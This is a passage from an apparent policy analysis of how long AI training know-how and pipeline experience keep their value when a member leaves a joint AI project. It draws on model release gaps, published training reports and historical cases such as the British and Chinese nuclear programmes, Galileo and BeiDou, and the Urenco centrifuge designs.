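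Companies may also hold back their best models, which makes the frontier look closer than it is. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the leading international mathematics competition but wasn't due for release for months. Safety testing explains part of such a delay, but a company whose model speeds up its own research also has a reason not to sell it to competitors. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Shlegeris thinks that competition has since made companies release models much sooner after training, so hidden models might now add a month or two to the measured gap in most cases.

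An open-weight model also doesn't reveal everything its developer knows. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Anyone can study the design of these models, and developers often publish papers about how they trained them, but outsiders learn much less about how developers chose and processed the text. Data may account for much of recent progress, and a departing member's knowledge of it could stay exclusive after its knowledge of model design has become common.

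### How rivals copied o1 and AlphaFold 2

The gap between models is a poor guide to how quickly know-how spreads, so it helps to look at particular discoveries. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several competitors followed within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Ho has also heard a rumour, which he finds plausible, that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the announcement.

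The other example in Epoch AI's newsletter is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won a scientific competition in late 2020 by a wide margin. A small academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew some high-level facts about AlphaFold 2's design, such as that it used attention and predicted structures directly from related protein sequences. It didn't know the exact architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's paper.

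The copy, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on one measure of how closely the predicted shapes matched the real ones, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold had used roughly half the training compute, which might explain some of the difference, but Ho thinks AlphaFold 2 also had the more efficient design. So a small team with a few hints got most of the benefit in seven months, but the details it lacked still had some value.

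In both cases, outsiders gained a lot just from learning that the breakthrough was possible. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which many athletes ran soon after the first one had. Before a breakthrough, a laboratory has to divide its effort between many approaches, and when an early experiment fails, it can't tell whether the idea is wrong or needs more work. Afterwards, it can put most of its people on one approach and keep going when experiments fail.

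Suppose a team has ten plausible ideas, exactly one of which works, and needs three months to test each. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will take 16.5 months on average to find the right one. If a rival's product shows that the answer must be one of two, the average drops to 4.5 months, even though the rival has revealed nothing about how to carry out the idea.

Compartments can do little to contain such hints. If the project sells a new kind of model, everyone in the world gets the hint, and if it keeps the model secret, its own members still do. Even the summary that Dr. Chen received in RAND's example would let her country start searching for the recipe the day she got home, knowing which results to look for. A compartment that hides the details still delays the member, since RoseTTAFold took months to develop even with hints, but the delay may be much shorter than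 the time the original discovery took.

### Secrets that lasted

Followers seem to catch up quickly partly because people usually count from the day a company announces its discovery. OpenAI had the work that became o1, reportedly called Q*, by November 2023 at the latest, but outsiders first saw the model ten months later, when OpenAI announced it. Counting from November 2023, the secret lasted about ten and a half months if Anthropic really needed two weeks after the announcement, or 14 months if the endpoint is DeepSeek's release.

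So the public lag for a major discovery is the time the holder keeps it hidden plus the time outsiders then take to copy it. The holder largely controls the first, though leaks and independent discovery can shorten it, and has little influence over the second. A project that sells its best models as soon as they are ready would have only the copying time, which for o1 was four months at most. A project that uses its best models internally for a year before selling them would have both, and its know-how would be worth more to a member that left during that year.

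The Chinchilla correction also stayed private for a time. Shlegeris says people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about it before DeepMind published it in 2022, though he doesn't say how long before. Several companies had evidently reached much the same result on their own without publishing it. A researcher who left one of them for a university would have had a valuable secret, but might have had nothing new to offer another leading company. How long outsiders take to catch up therefore depends on which outsiders a departing member has to compete with.

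Shlegeris's third example is about the limits of a method. He thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before others that training agents with more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. Such knowledge may stay private for longer than a successful method does, because no product reveals it and companies have little reason to publish it. Yet it could save a departing member a lot of money.

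He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about training models to reason with reinforcement learning. If that is true, OpenAI had one of the industry's most valuable secrets and didn't realise it was a secret. The managers of a joint project could easily make the same mistake and leave an important discovery unprotected. They could also make the opposite mistake and waste effort guarding something competitors already know.

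### What inside information is worth

Shlegeris has tried to measure the value of inside knowledge in time. He imagines choosing between a job at a frontier AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that shows everything he would otherwise know some months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. AI company staff he has asked gave similar answers, but there has been no proper survey.

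Shlegeris was estimating how much inside information would help him make AI safer, so his figure is not a direct estimate of how far the public lags in building models. He considered safety research, the capabilities of new models, and algorithms and architecture, and thought algorithms had historically mattered least. In his view, no publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's language model of 2018, is important for understanding whether AI systems will behave as intended. Some of those changes matter a great deal to anyone who wants to build a model, so an engineer with the same access might put the figure much higher. If Shlegeris's figure did apply to building models, a departing member would have a head start of only about 1.3x at an efficiency gain of 3x a year, and 1.9x at 20x a year.

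Shlegeris's own position also makes the figure low, because he talks to researchers at the leading companies all the time and hears rumours that most outsiders don't. He guesses that a technical employee closes more than half, but not all, of the information gap between someone like him and the company's chief executive, because companies already restrict some knowledge to certain teams. A departing state with people in many teams would know more than a single employee.

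On the other hand, Shlegeris doesn't believe that the companies have much secret know-how about algorithms. His main evidence is that open-weight models are close behind despite having less compute and worse data. This is reasonable up to a point, but he notes in a footnote that distillation accounts for some of that closeness. His estimate is most useful as a lower limit for a member that wants to build models, and he expects it to go out of date once AI systems do much of the research.

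### Copying does not make up for a lack of compute

Outsiders who learn everything the project knows may still be unable to match its models. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling from the leaders' models. Any of these would help them catch up only if it helped them more than it helped the leaders. If both sides become twice as efficient, the leaders still have the same tenfold advantage.

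Ho doesn't expect poorer developers to innovate more than richer ones. Scarcity gives poorer developers a reason to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But most of a developer's compute goes on experiments, so those with less compute can test fewer ideas. Leading companies can also pay more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most notable innovations, including modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models, have come from companies with plenty of compute.

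Copying takes fewer resources than inventing, but the leaders can copy too. They read the papers of DeepSeek and Moonshot and can inspect their models, and researchers move in both directions. Copying also takes time, because a developer that instantly understood a competitor's new method would still need a training run of perhaps three months, during which the competitor would move further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what works. Ho also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms in related technologies increased a firm's own market value by 2% to 3%, which is a real benefit but far smaller than a tenfold one.

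Distillation is the only one of the three that clearly favours the follower, and Ho thinks it narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. He concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. He admits that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this. However, reasoning models came from OpenAI, which has some of the most compute in the industry.

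The same reasoning applies to a departing member. If it has a tenth of the compute of the outsiders it competes with, it would need methods 10 times as efficient as theirs to draw level. That is a lead of 25 months if efficiency improves 3x a year, or about nine months if it improves 20x a year. Few of the lags discussed here are that long. A member with as much compute as its competitors would benefit from a lead of even a few months. Outside the race at the frontier, a member with a fixed goal can wait for the cost of reaching it to fall, and copying know-how lets it reach that goal sooner.

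### A rough estimate of the public lag

The evidence supports different lags for different kinds of know-how. The figures below are judgements, and the last row has the least behind it.

| Kind of know-how | Likely public lag | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvements in methods | 3 to 6 months | Gaps between models; Shlegeris's estimate as a lower limit |
| A major idea, once outsiders have seen it work | A few weeks to 7 months | Copies of o1 and AlphaFold 2 |
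| A major idea that the project keeps out of sight | About a year, counted from its discovery | o1 |
| Data recipes and failed experiments | Unknown, possibly well over a year | Few developers publish them |

Outsiders' lags might be longer with a joint project. The evidence above comes from an industry in which several leading companies compete, hire one another's staff and sell access to their models. If the project absorbed most of those companies, the outsiders would be weaker and hear fewer rumours, and they might have no comparable model to distil from. A departing member would then keep its advantage for longer than an engineer who changes companies does today.

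Outsiders would catch up faster if the departing member shared what it knew. It might publish its methods to win allies, release an open-weight model, or lose its staff to foreign companies that pay better. Any of these would end both the project's and the member's advantage over the rest of the world. The project can't prevent this after the exit, so it has to consider how far the knowledge might spread as well as what the former member could do with it.

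## Does experience of running the training pipeline keep its value longer?

Outsiders can copy a method from a paper, a rumour or a finished model, but it is much harder to learn from these how to keep a large training run going when something breaks. Engineers acquire this part of pipeline experience mostly by doing the work. It probably keeps its use value longer than most recipes if they stay in practice. Its exclusive value depends on the size of the run. Developers now publish so much about mid-sized runs that an outsider can learn a lot of what a departing member's staff would know about them, but few people have worked on the very largest runs.

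### What engineers learn by training models

AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a large part of the skill is knowing which experiments to trust. Small tests use little compute but can be misleading. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi met this problem when choosing training data for a family of six models (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2). The mix of data that did best in models with 1.5 billion parameters was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion. Mathematics and instruction-style text help small models quickly but soon stop adding much, while ordinary web text becomes more useful as models grow. A team that tested only small models would have missed this, though the mistake would have been small, since the predicted gap between the best and worst mixes was about two points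 on the benchmark average.

Published advice can also fail when applied to a different model. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the open-source AI company Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The company's engineers had read that code should make up 25% of the training data because it improves other skills too. When they tried this, the model got significantly worse at English, so they cut the share to 10%.

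Engineers also learn how to find faults. SmolLM3 was trained on 384 H100 chips for nearly a month, and training speed collapsed within hours. The storage system was deleting parts of the dataset to make room and then fetching them again. The team moved the data onto each machine. When the speed kept dropping, they reproduced the problem on a single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware, and eventually traced it to the program that fed text to the model. This program built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so the problem had not appeared in the team's shorter tests.

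The next fault did not show up in the training error. After about a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was performing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team had split the model across pairs of chips and accidentally given both halves the same random starting numbers, so it had to restart training. It found the bug within a day because it had already tested almost everything else and had kept intermediate copies of the older model for comparison. A departing member's engineers would remember to make this comparison, but the old copies would stay on the project's servers.

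OpenAI had a similar experience with a far larger model. In April 2025 it published a conversation between Sam Altman, its chief executive, and three of the people who built GPT-4.5. During the training run, the team had several problems whose symptoms seemed different, and voted on the likely cause. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary, the correct explanation got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the public software library OpenAI was using, and fixing it made all the symptoms go away.

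Many apparent problems during training turn out to be harmless. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated notes, has excerpts from the same conversation, including an estimate that things look really bad and then turn out fine about half the time. One of the Abu Dhabi team's smaller models, for example, lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro midway through training and had recovered by the next test. An inexperienced team might have stopped the run or spent days looking for a bug.

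Post-training requires a different kind of experience. For its largest model, the Abu Dhabi team built environments in which the model could search for information, use tools or deal with a simulated customer, and wrote programs to score the results. It then trained a separate version of the model for each of five fields and merged them. The team had to change this method for smaller models. Training the smallest on mathematics alone made its outputs lose too much variety, so the team alternated between mathematics and coding.

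Engineers also remember what failed, which outsiders can rarely read about. The Hugging Face engineers write that research reports show only what worked and make every decision look obvious in hindsight.

### What carries over to the next run

The best-documented example of both lasting skill and short-lived settings is how developers handle loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's training error. Google's PaLM had roughly 20 in 2022, according to *COPUS* (2026). The engineers went back to a saved copy from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. Meta's engineers had similar trouble with their OPT model, and lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, before restarting.

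The standard response to a jump in a model's error during training is still to go back to an earlier saved copy. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, needed 40 such rollbacks in pre-training. At one point, five of the six restarts that got far enough failed at almost the same step because the error jumped again. Engineers got past it by going back another 3,500 steps, but further spikes followed. The system then restarted from the same saved copy more than forty times, and training progressed only after a rollback to an earlier copy. The team deliberately sets no limit on these automatic restarts, because engineers use repeated failures as a sign that someone needs to decide how far back to go.

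The software that watched for spikes followed a design from the team's previous model, K2-V2, but its thresholds were specific to the new run. It triggered a restart if the error stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once, which would make no sense for a model whose error was normally higher. Experience with K2-V2 was also a poor guide to when spikes would come. In *K2-V2* (2025), the vast majority came in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, only 43% to 67% did. The team suspects that keeping the learning rate high caused the later spikes.

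Sometimes the old remedy isn't enough. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks got the Chinese developer's trillion-parameter models training again but didn't prevent further spikes. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing network decides which parts handle each piece of text. DeepSeek found that training was more stable when it worked out the routing in advance, so that the router and the rest of the model no longer changed in lockstep. It also wrote software that detects a spike, rolls training back a short way and temporarily turns this method on. Because DeepSeek published the fix, it still has use value but no exclusive value.

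The table generalises from these cases. The entries are judgements, and they leave out hardware-specific optimizations, which mostly last as long as the chips.

| Task | What carries over | What engineers have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting large runs from small ones | Testing at several sizes and fitting a trend | The trend itself and the best data mix |
| Watching a run | The design of the monitoring software; a sense of which alarms to ignore | Thresholds, and expectations about when trouble will come |
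| Finding faults | What to record, and how to rule causes out | The particular fix |
| Building reinforcement-learning environments | How to design tasks and score them reliably | The order of training stages, and tasks that have become too easy |

A large increase in scale can make even good infrastructure obsolete. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the GPT-4.5 conversation that the company could not have trained the model on GPT-4's exact software stack. The new run needed more computing power than any one cluster had, so engineers had to spread it over several clusters and change how the system tracked its state. Preparation began about a year before training and included several large trial runs solely to reduce risk. Knowing that such trials are worth running would be useful to a departing member for years, but a detailed memory of GPT-4's stack would already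 have been of limited use for the next model.

Statistics can't yet show how long this kind of advantage lasts. Mertens and colleagues estimated developer effects as averages over the whole period, so their results don't show whether a company's skill was growing or fading.

### How few people could retrain GPT-4

Altman asked the GPT-4.5 team how small a group from OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with everything the company had since learned. Alex Paino, who worked on the machine-learning side of the project, guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to a remark that Deciphr AI quotes. Paino had some basis for his guess, because OpenAI had already used methods from the GPT-4.5 programme to train GPT-4o, a model of roughly GPT-4's level, with a much smaller team.

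This gives some support to the view that a departing member's knowledge goes stale. GPT-4 was the most capable model when it came out in March 2023, and two years later OpenAI thought a handful of engineers could reproduce it. By then, most of the skill the original team had used was built into better software and methods. A member that had left OpenAI in 2022 with the original experience would have had to work much harder to produce the same model.

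But Paino was talking about OpenAI's own staff, working with OpenAI's tools. For a joint project, his estimate also means that five or ten people could take home to a member state the ability to run a whole pipeline. Suppose a project of 2,000 people keeps 99% of its staff in narrow compartments and lets the remaining 20 see everything. If eight of the 20 come from the same country, the compartments do little to stop that country from leaving with a complete team. The project can prevent this by spreading the full-access roles across its member states, which is less of a burden than restricting everybody.

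The eight would leave without the project's software, but that is less of a handicap than it used to be. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3 using training frameworks that anyone can download, and that adding post-training or image handling would take a few more people. This is an offhand estimate, like Paino's figure, and nobody has tested either by giving a few engineers a cluster. If both are about right, the departing team's advantage over outsiders is small for models of this size.

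Outsiders also have more to learn from than they did a year ago. For all six *K2-Horizon* models, the Abu Dhabi team released training logs, intermediate copies, data and code, and also the software that produced the data, which developers very rarely share. In August 2026 Sam Foreman of Argonne National Laboratory, an American government research centre, taught a course for supercomputer users who might be new to training language models. About an hour of it covered how to keep a training run going through crashes, according to the slides, *pretraining llms* (Foreman, 2026). The course would spare a new team some of the mistakes that earlier teams made, though it wouldn't make anyone an expert.

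This public experience comes from training runs that used far less compute than those at the frontier. By the usual formula, pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the stage that extended it to long documents. That is about 1/27 of the speculative estimate for GPT-5, which was released more than a year earlier. If a project trains on several clusters at once, its engineers will meet problems that nobody has described in public, and a departing member's advantage over others would be the experience gained from these problems.

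### What employers pay to keep people and their knowledge

AI companies know better than outside analysts what their engineers know, so their behaviour is indirect evidence of what that knowledge is worth. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had non-compete agreements with some of its British staff, which barred them from working for a competitor for a period after leaving. The period was commonly six months for people working on its Gemini models and a year for some senior researchers, and they stayed on the payroll throughout.

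DeepMind's non-compete is only weak evidence that a senior researcher's knowledge stays worth protecting for about a year, which is longer than most of the public lags estimated earlier. If the company pays someone $350,000 to stay at home for a year, that shows only that it values the delay at $350,000 or more, a tiny amount beside the price of a frontier training run. A non-compete also discourages people from resigning, because few researchers want to sit out a year in a field that moves this fast, so DeepMind might want one even if its secrets lasted only a month. The absence of such agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic isn't evidence of how long their secrets last, since California, where both are based, doesn't enforce most non-competes.

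Pay is just as hard to interpret. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had an obvious interest in how people saw his competitor's recruiting. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Deitke had helped build openly published models at a non-profit institute before starting a company, so Meta was evidently paying mainly for the work it expected him to do, rather than for a frontier competitor's secrets.

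Ordinary salaries have the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic still pay junior staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI. But the American companies have far more compute, which makes a good researcher more productive and so worth more to them, whether or not that person knows any secrets. A company may also pay to keep someone away from a competitor, in which case the offer partly reflects the harm that person could do elsewhere.

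The remaining evidence comes from lawsuits. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken source code and other confidential material to their new jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the case in February 2026 and a revised one on 15 June, this time with prejudice, so xAI can't file it again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI hadn't adequately shown that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to take secrets, or that Li revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. No appeal appears to have been reported.

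The lawsuit doesn't show whether the code was valuable. The dismissal was about OpenAI's conduct, and xAI could have sued even over code of little value, since legal fees are small for a company of its size and Musk has fought OpenAI in court for other reasons.

Trade-secret cases are better evidence about files than about experience. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) explains that a trade secret must draw its value from being secret, that its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it, and that a claim of theft requires improper means. A company would find it much harder to identify an engineer's sense of when to ignore an alarming graph than a stolen file, and courts generally let employees take their general skills with them. The shortage of successful lawsuits over pipeline experience is therefore almost no evidence of what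 that experience is worth.

### Skill that nobody uses

Experience fades when an organisation stops using it. Economists have measured this in factories, where they can count both the units produced and the hours of labour in each. The usual model treats experience as a stock that grows with production and loses part of its value every month:

K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

K is the stock of experience, q is the month's output, and λ is the share of old experience that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nothing is forgotten.

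In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated λ at about 0.75 for the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would have kept only 3% of its experience. They also found that yards which started later were more productive at the start than the early ones had been, but once they were building, they didn't benefit from what other yards learned. A new AI developer may be in a similar position if it can start from public knowledge but has to learn the rest by itself.

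The Liberty ship estimate is probably too extreme. Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) used better data from the yards and found losses of about 4% to 6% a month. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) found a similar rate, about 4%, for Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. After Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, each aircraft took more labour than the usual learning curve predicted. Benkard also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next.

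Losing half of the stock of experience cuts workers' productivity by less than half. A common rule of thumb in manufacturing is that each doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20%. The last column uses this rule to convert the loss of experience into extra labour. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the studies.

| Study | Monthly loss | Experience left after one idle year | After two idle years | Labour per unit after one idle year |
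|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 3x |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 4% to 6% | 48% to 61% | 23% to 38% | 1.2x to 1.3x |
| Benkard, TriStar | 4% | 61% | 38% | 1.2x |

These rates are a weak guide to AI. A shipyard had thousands of workers, many of whom soon left, and this turnover was probably one reason why shipyards and aircraft factories lost know-how. A departing member could keep a few dozen engineers by paying them well. On the other hand, an AI company stores much of what it learns in its code, logs and monitoring software. The member would lose all of these on the day it left, and its engineers would have to make up for them from memory.

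The consequences are worst for a member without a large cluster. If it took two years to build one, at Benkard's rate the member would have 38% of its original experience left when its first big run began. By the same rule of thumb, each run would need about 37% more labour than before, which a government could easily afford. The larger problem is that its engineers would have worked only on much smaller runs. If training runs kept growing 5x a year, the largest would by then use 25 times as much compute as any the engineers had worked on. OpenAI needed a new stack when it aimed for only a tenfold increase.

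The member could keep its engineers in practice on a smaller cluster or on rented chips. Hugging Face believes that a team which trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one which trains a model every year, and a few hundred chips would be enough to train one every quarter. Small runs would maintain general habits, such as testing each change and comparing results with earlier models, but they would be poor practice for failures that appear only at scale. For example, Hugging Face's previous model fitted on one chip, so its engineers had no reason to discover a bug that ruined a trillion tokens of training when they split the next model across two.

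## What did earlier departures from advanced technology projects show?

Engineers have had to rebuild large projects partly from memory in nuclear weapons, satellite navigation and chipmaking. Britain and China each tested a nuclear weapon within about four to six years after their partners, the United States and the Soviet Union, cut them off. They spent much of that time building factories, and what they had learned from their partners was still good enough to use when the factories were ready.

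### Britain after 1946

Britain is the closest example of a member leaving a joint project, although the United States pushed it out. The two countries merged their wartime bomb programmes in August 1943. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) reports that 19 British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and that six of them became heads of joint groups. About 35 more worked on uranium at Berkeley. The Americans kept British scientists out of the Los Alamos groups that prepared and studied plutonium, and out of the factories that made it.

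An American law that took effect on 1 January 1947 ended the sharing of classified information about nuclear weapons research with foreign countries, including Britain, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Some British scientists lost access to papers they had written. A week after the law took effect, a committee of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb, and Britain tested one on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months later.

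Canada, the third wartime partner, helped Britain learn about plutonium. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing, 1974) describes a British team there of twelve chemists and engineers, with five assistants, who had about nine months to develop a factory method for extracting plutonium. They had only about 20 milligrams to work with, and they finished on time. But a trial plant in Canada ran a year late, and in the summer of 1949 Christopher Hinton, the engineer who ran the British factories, feared he would miss his deadline. News that the trial had worked arrived on the morning of a crisis meeting. The British factory made its first plutonium on 31 March 1952, about six months before Britain's first atomic test.

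The American restriction made the British programme harder but didn't stop it, partly because another partner was willing to share relevant knowledge and materials. A joint AI project would have the same problem if it hid something from one member but let it be known to another that was willing to pass it on.

Historians disagree about how much the wartime work helped. Fakley writes that the British programme would have gone very differently without it. He was a senior scientist at the Ministry of Defence, and William Penney, who had led the design of the British bomb, edited his text, so neither was a neutral judge. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, note that Britain took longer to copy the wartime bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. They attribute this to tacit knowledge, which, much like pipeline experience, is practical skill that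 people can't write down and have to learn by doing.

Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, and Soviet physicists copied it in four years. Britain took almost two years longer to build its own, although it had several of Fuchs's former colleagues and Fuchs himself until his arrest in 1950. The likeliest reason is that the Soviet Union gave its project more money and higher priority, and Britain's first-hand experience did not make up for the difference. Stalin put the bomb ahead of almost everything else, while Britain spent only £44 million on its nuclear weapons facilities between 1946 and early 1953.

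### China after the Soviet advisers left

In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete atomic industry and to supply a teaching model of a bomb, with blueprints. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to trace what followed. A former Chinese vice-minister recalled more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the ministry responsible, while according to Russian sources 640 worked in the nuclear programme. The specialists chose sites, designed plants, installed equipment and trained Chinese staff.

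Moscow let the specialists discuss only a bomb design from 1951, because Soviet leaders had refused a proposal to share a better one. Each specialist could also lecture only on the part of that design he had been responsible for. This second restriction resembles compartmentalization, but it presumably achieved little, because the Chinese could listen to every lecturer and put the parts together. The specialists later recalled that the Chinese had learned everything they wanted within the limits set by Moscow. The ban on newer designs was more effective, because combining the lectures could not reveal those designs.

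The restrictions also made the specialists less useful. According to a 1957 report to the Soviet leadership, several advisers had never been told what they could disclose. They were afraid, so they said little or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. A missile expert who wasn't sure whether he could answer a question had to ask Moscow, which told him not to answer.

The Soviet Union never delivered the teaching model to China. By one account, it sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year. On 20 June 1959 Moscow wrote that it was withholding the model to avoid endangering talks on a nuclear test ban, though Shen and Xia think the main reason was Khrushchev's anger at China's shelling of an island off Taiwan the year before. By 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the nuclear industry had left, taking important blueprints with them. Only nine of the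 30 promised industrial projects were complete. Another nine had to shut down because equipment and materials had not arrived, and Chinese engineers often had to restart designs from scratch.

Soviet specialists left China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou while they were still installing equipment. The plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October that year. As in Britain, the test came within months of the material becoming available, so designing the bomb probably didn't hold the programme back.

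| Programme | What it had from others | Counted from | First test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Early British research | Army takes over, summer 1942 | July 1945 | About 3 years |
| Soviet Union | Stolen descriptions | End of the war, August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | Staff who had worked on parts of the wartime project | Decision, January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
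| China | Training, an old design, half-built plants | Last advisers leave, August 1960 | October 1964 | 4 years 2 months |

The figure for China is flattering because it leaves out the years of Soviet help. Counted from the 1957 agreement, China took seven years.

Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that the Soviet withdrawal slowed the programme but came too late to stop it. A secretary at the Soviet embassy later called the decision to withhold the model bomb a blunder because it, too, came too late and left Moscow with no leverage. The Soviet Union had planned to finish its projects by 1959 or 1960, so the break may have delayed China by a few years.

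It is harder to say how much time the earlier help saved. Soviet officials claimed it saved at least 15 years, but *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that claim. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate their own role. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union had kept no secrets from China, which Shen and Xia's evidence contradicts, while Chinese leaders wanted credit for self-reliance.

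China's missile programme is a clearer example of an obsolete design that was still worth having. The Soviet Union supplied the R-2, a missile its own forces had already retired, which was an improved version of Germany's wartime V-2. Qian Xuesen, who ran China's missile research, told Chinese soldiers that the R-2 was not advanced but would save them from detours. China launched its first short-range ballistic missile on 5 November 1960, less than three months after the last Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home.

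### Galileo and BeiDou

China joined Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation project, in 2003. *From reusable rockets to deep-sea dives* says China pledged €230 million, though other sources often give €200 million. Dinerman writes in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay* that China wanted to launch Galileo satellites on its own rockets and to learn what building a modern navigation system involved. It already had a basic regional system, BeiDou. The Europeans refused China full membership and kept it out of Galileo's encrypted service for governments and armed forces.

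China bought at least one important component, atomic clocks, from a supplier. Navigation satellites need extremely accurate clocks because a receiver works out its position from the timing of their signals. AstroSpace's *Il sistema di navigazione BeiDou e le sue radici europee* (2020), which relies on reporting by Reuters, says that China failed to buy atomic clocks from the European aerospace company EADS but obtained 20 from a Swiss manufacturer between 2003 and 2007. It says Chinese engineers may plausibly have copied these for BeiDou, and a Chinese state laboratory later reportedly built ten of its own. The project's membership rules had no effect on this purchase.

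China was developing a better version of BeiDou before its part in Galileo had ended. According to *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*, the work began while arguments between Galileo's contractors were delaying the European satellites. China launched the first satellite of the new version in 2007, offered a regional service from the end of 2012 and completed a global system in 2020. BeiDou became fully operational before Galileo, as Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* had suggested it might.

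Galileo deserves little of the credit for China's new system. China had put navigation satellites into orbit before it joined Galileo, and it then spent well over a decade and a great deal of money on the new system. The evidence for copying comes from journalists who had no access to the Chinese programme. If China did copy the clocks, it may have saved years of work on that component, but it still had to build the rest of the system.

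China's departure also caused a problem that had little to do with know-how. The Space Review reported that at a meeting in December 2008 China refused to move BeiDou's planned frequencies, which overlapped with those of Galileo's encrypted service. It said the overlap could have made that service nearly useless to European armed forces. Keeping know-how in compartments could not have prevented this, because a navigation system's frequencies are public.

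### The centrifuge designs from Urenco

Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, grew out of a treaty that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed in 1970. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch contractors from 1972 to 1975 and stole designs. Because he was an employee and Pakistan was never a member, we can learn little from the case about how a state leaves a project, but it is the best evidence of how long stolen know-how can stay useful.

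The contractor's staff did not enforce security rules that should have kept much of this knowledge from Khan. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without the right clearance and was asked to translate German design documents. In October 1975 his employer moved him away from enrichment work because of suspicions about him, and that December he went home to Pakistan. He took designs with him and knew which companies supplied the parts, knowledge that many accounts describe as just as valuable as the designs.

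Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the early to mid-1980s, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. It could probably have tested years earlier but waited until India had done so, which makes the test date a poor measure of its progress. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that China reportedly gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982. This seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's program, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb.

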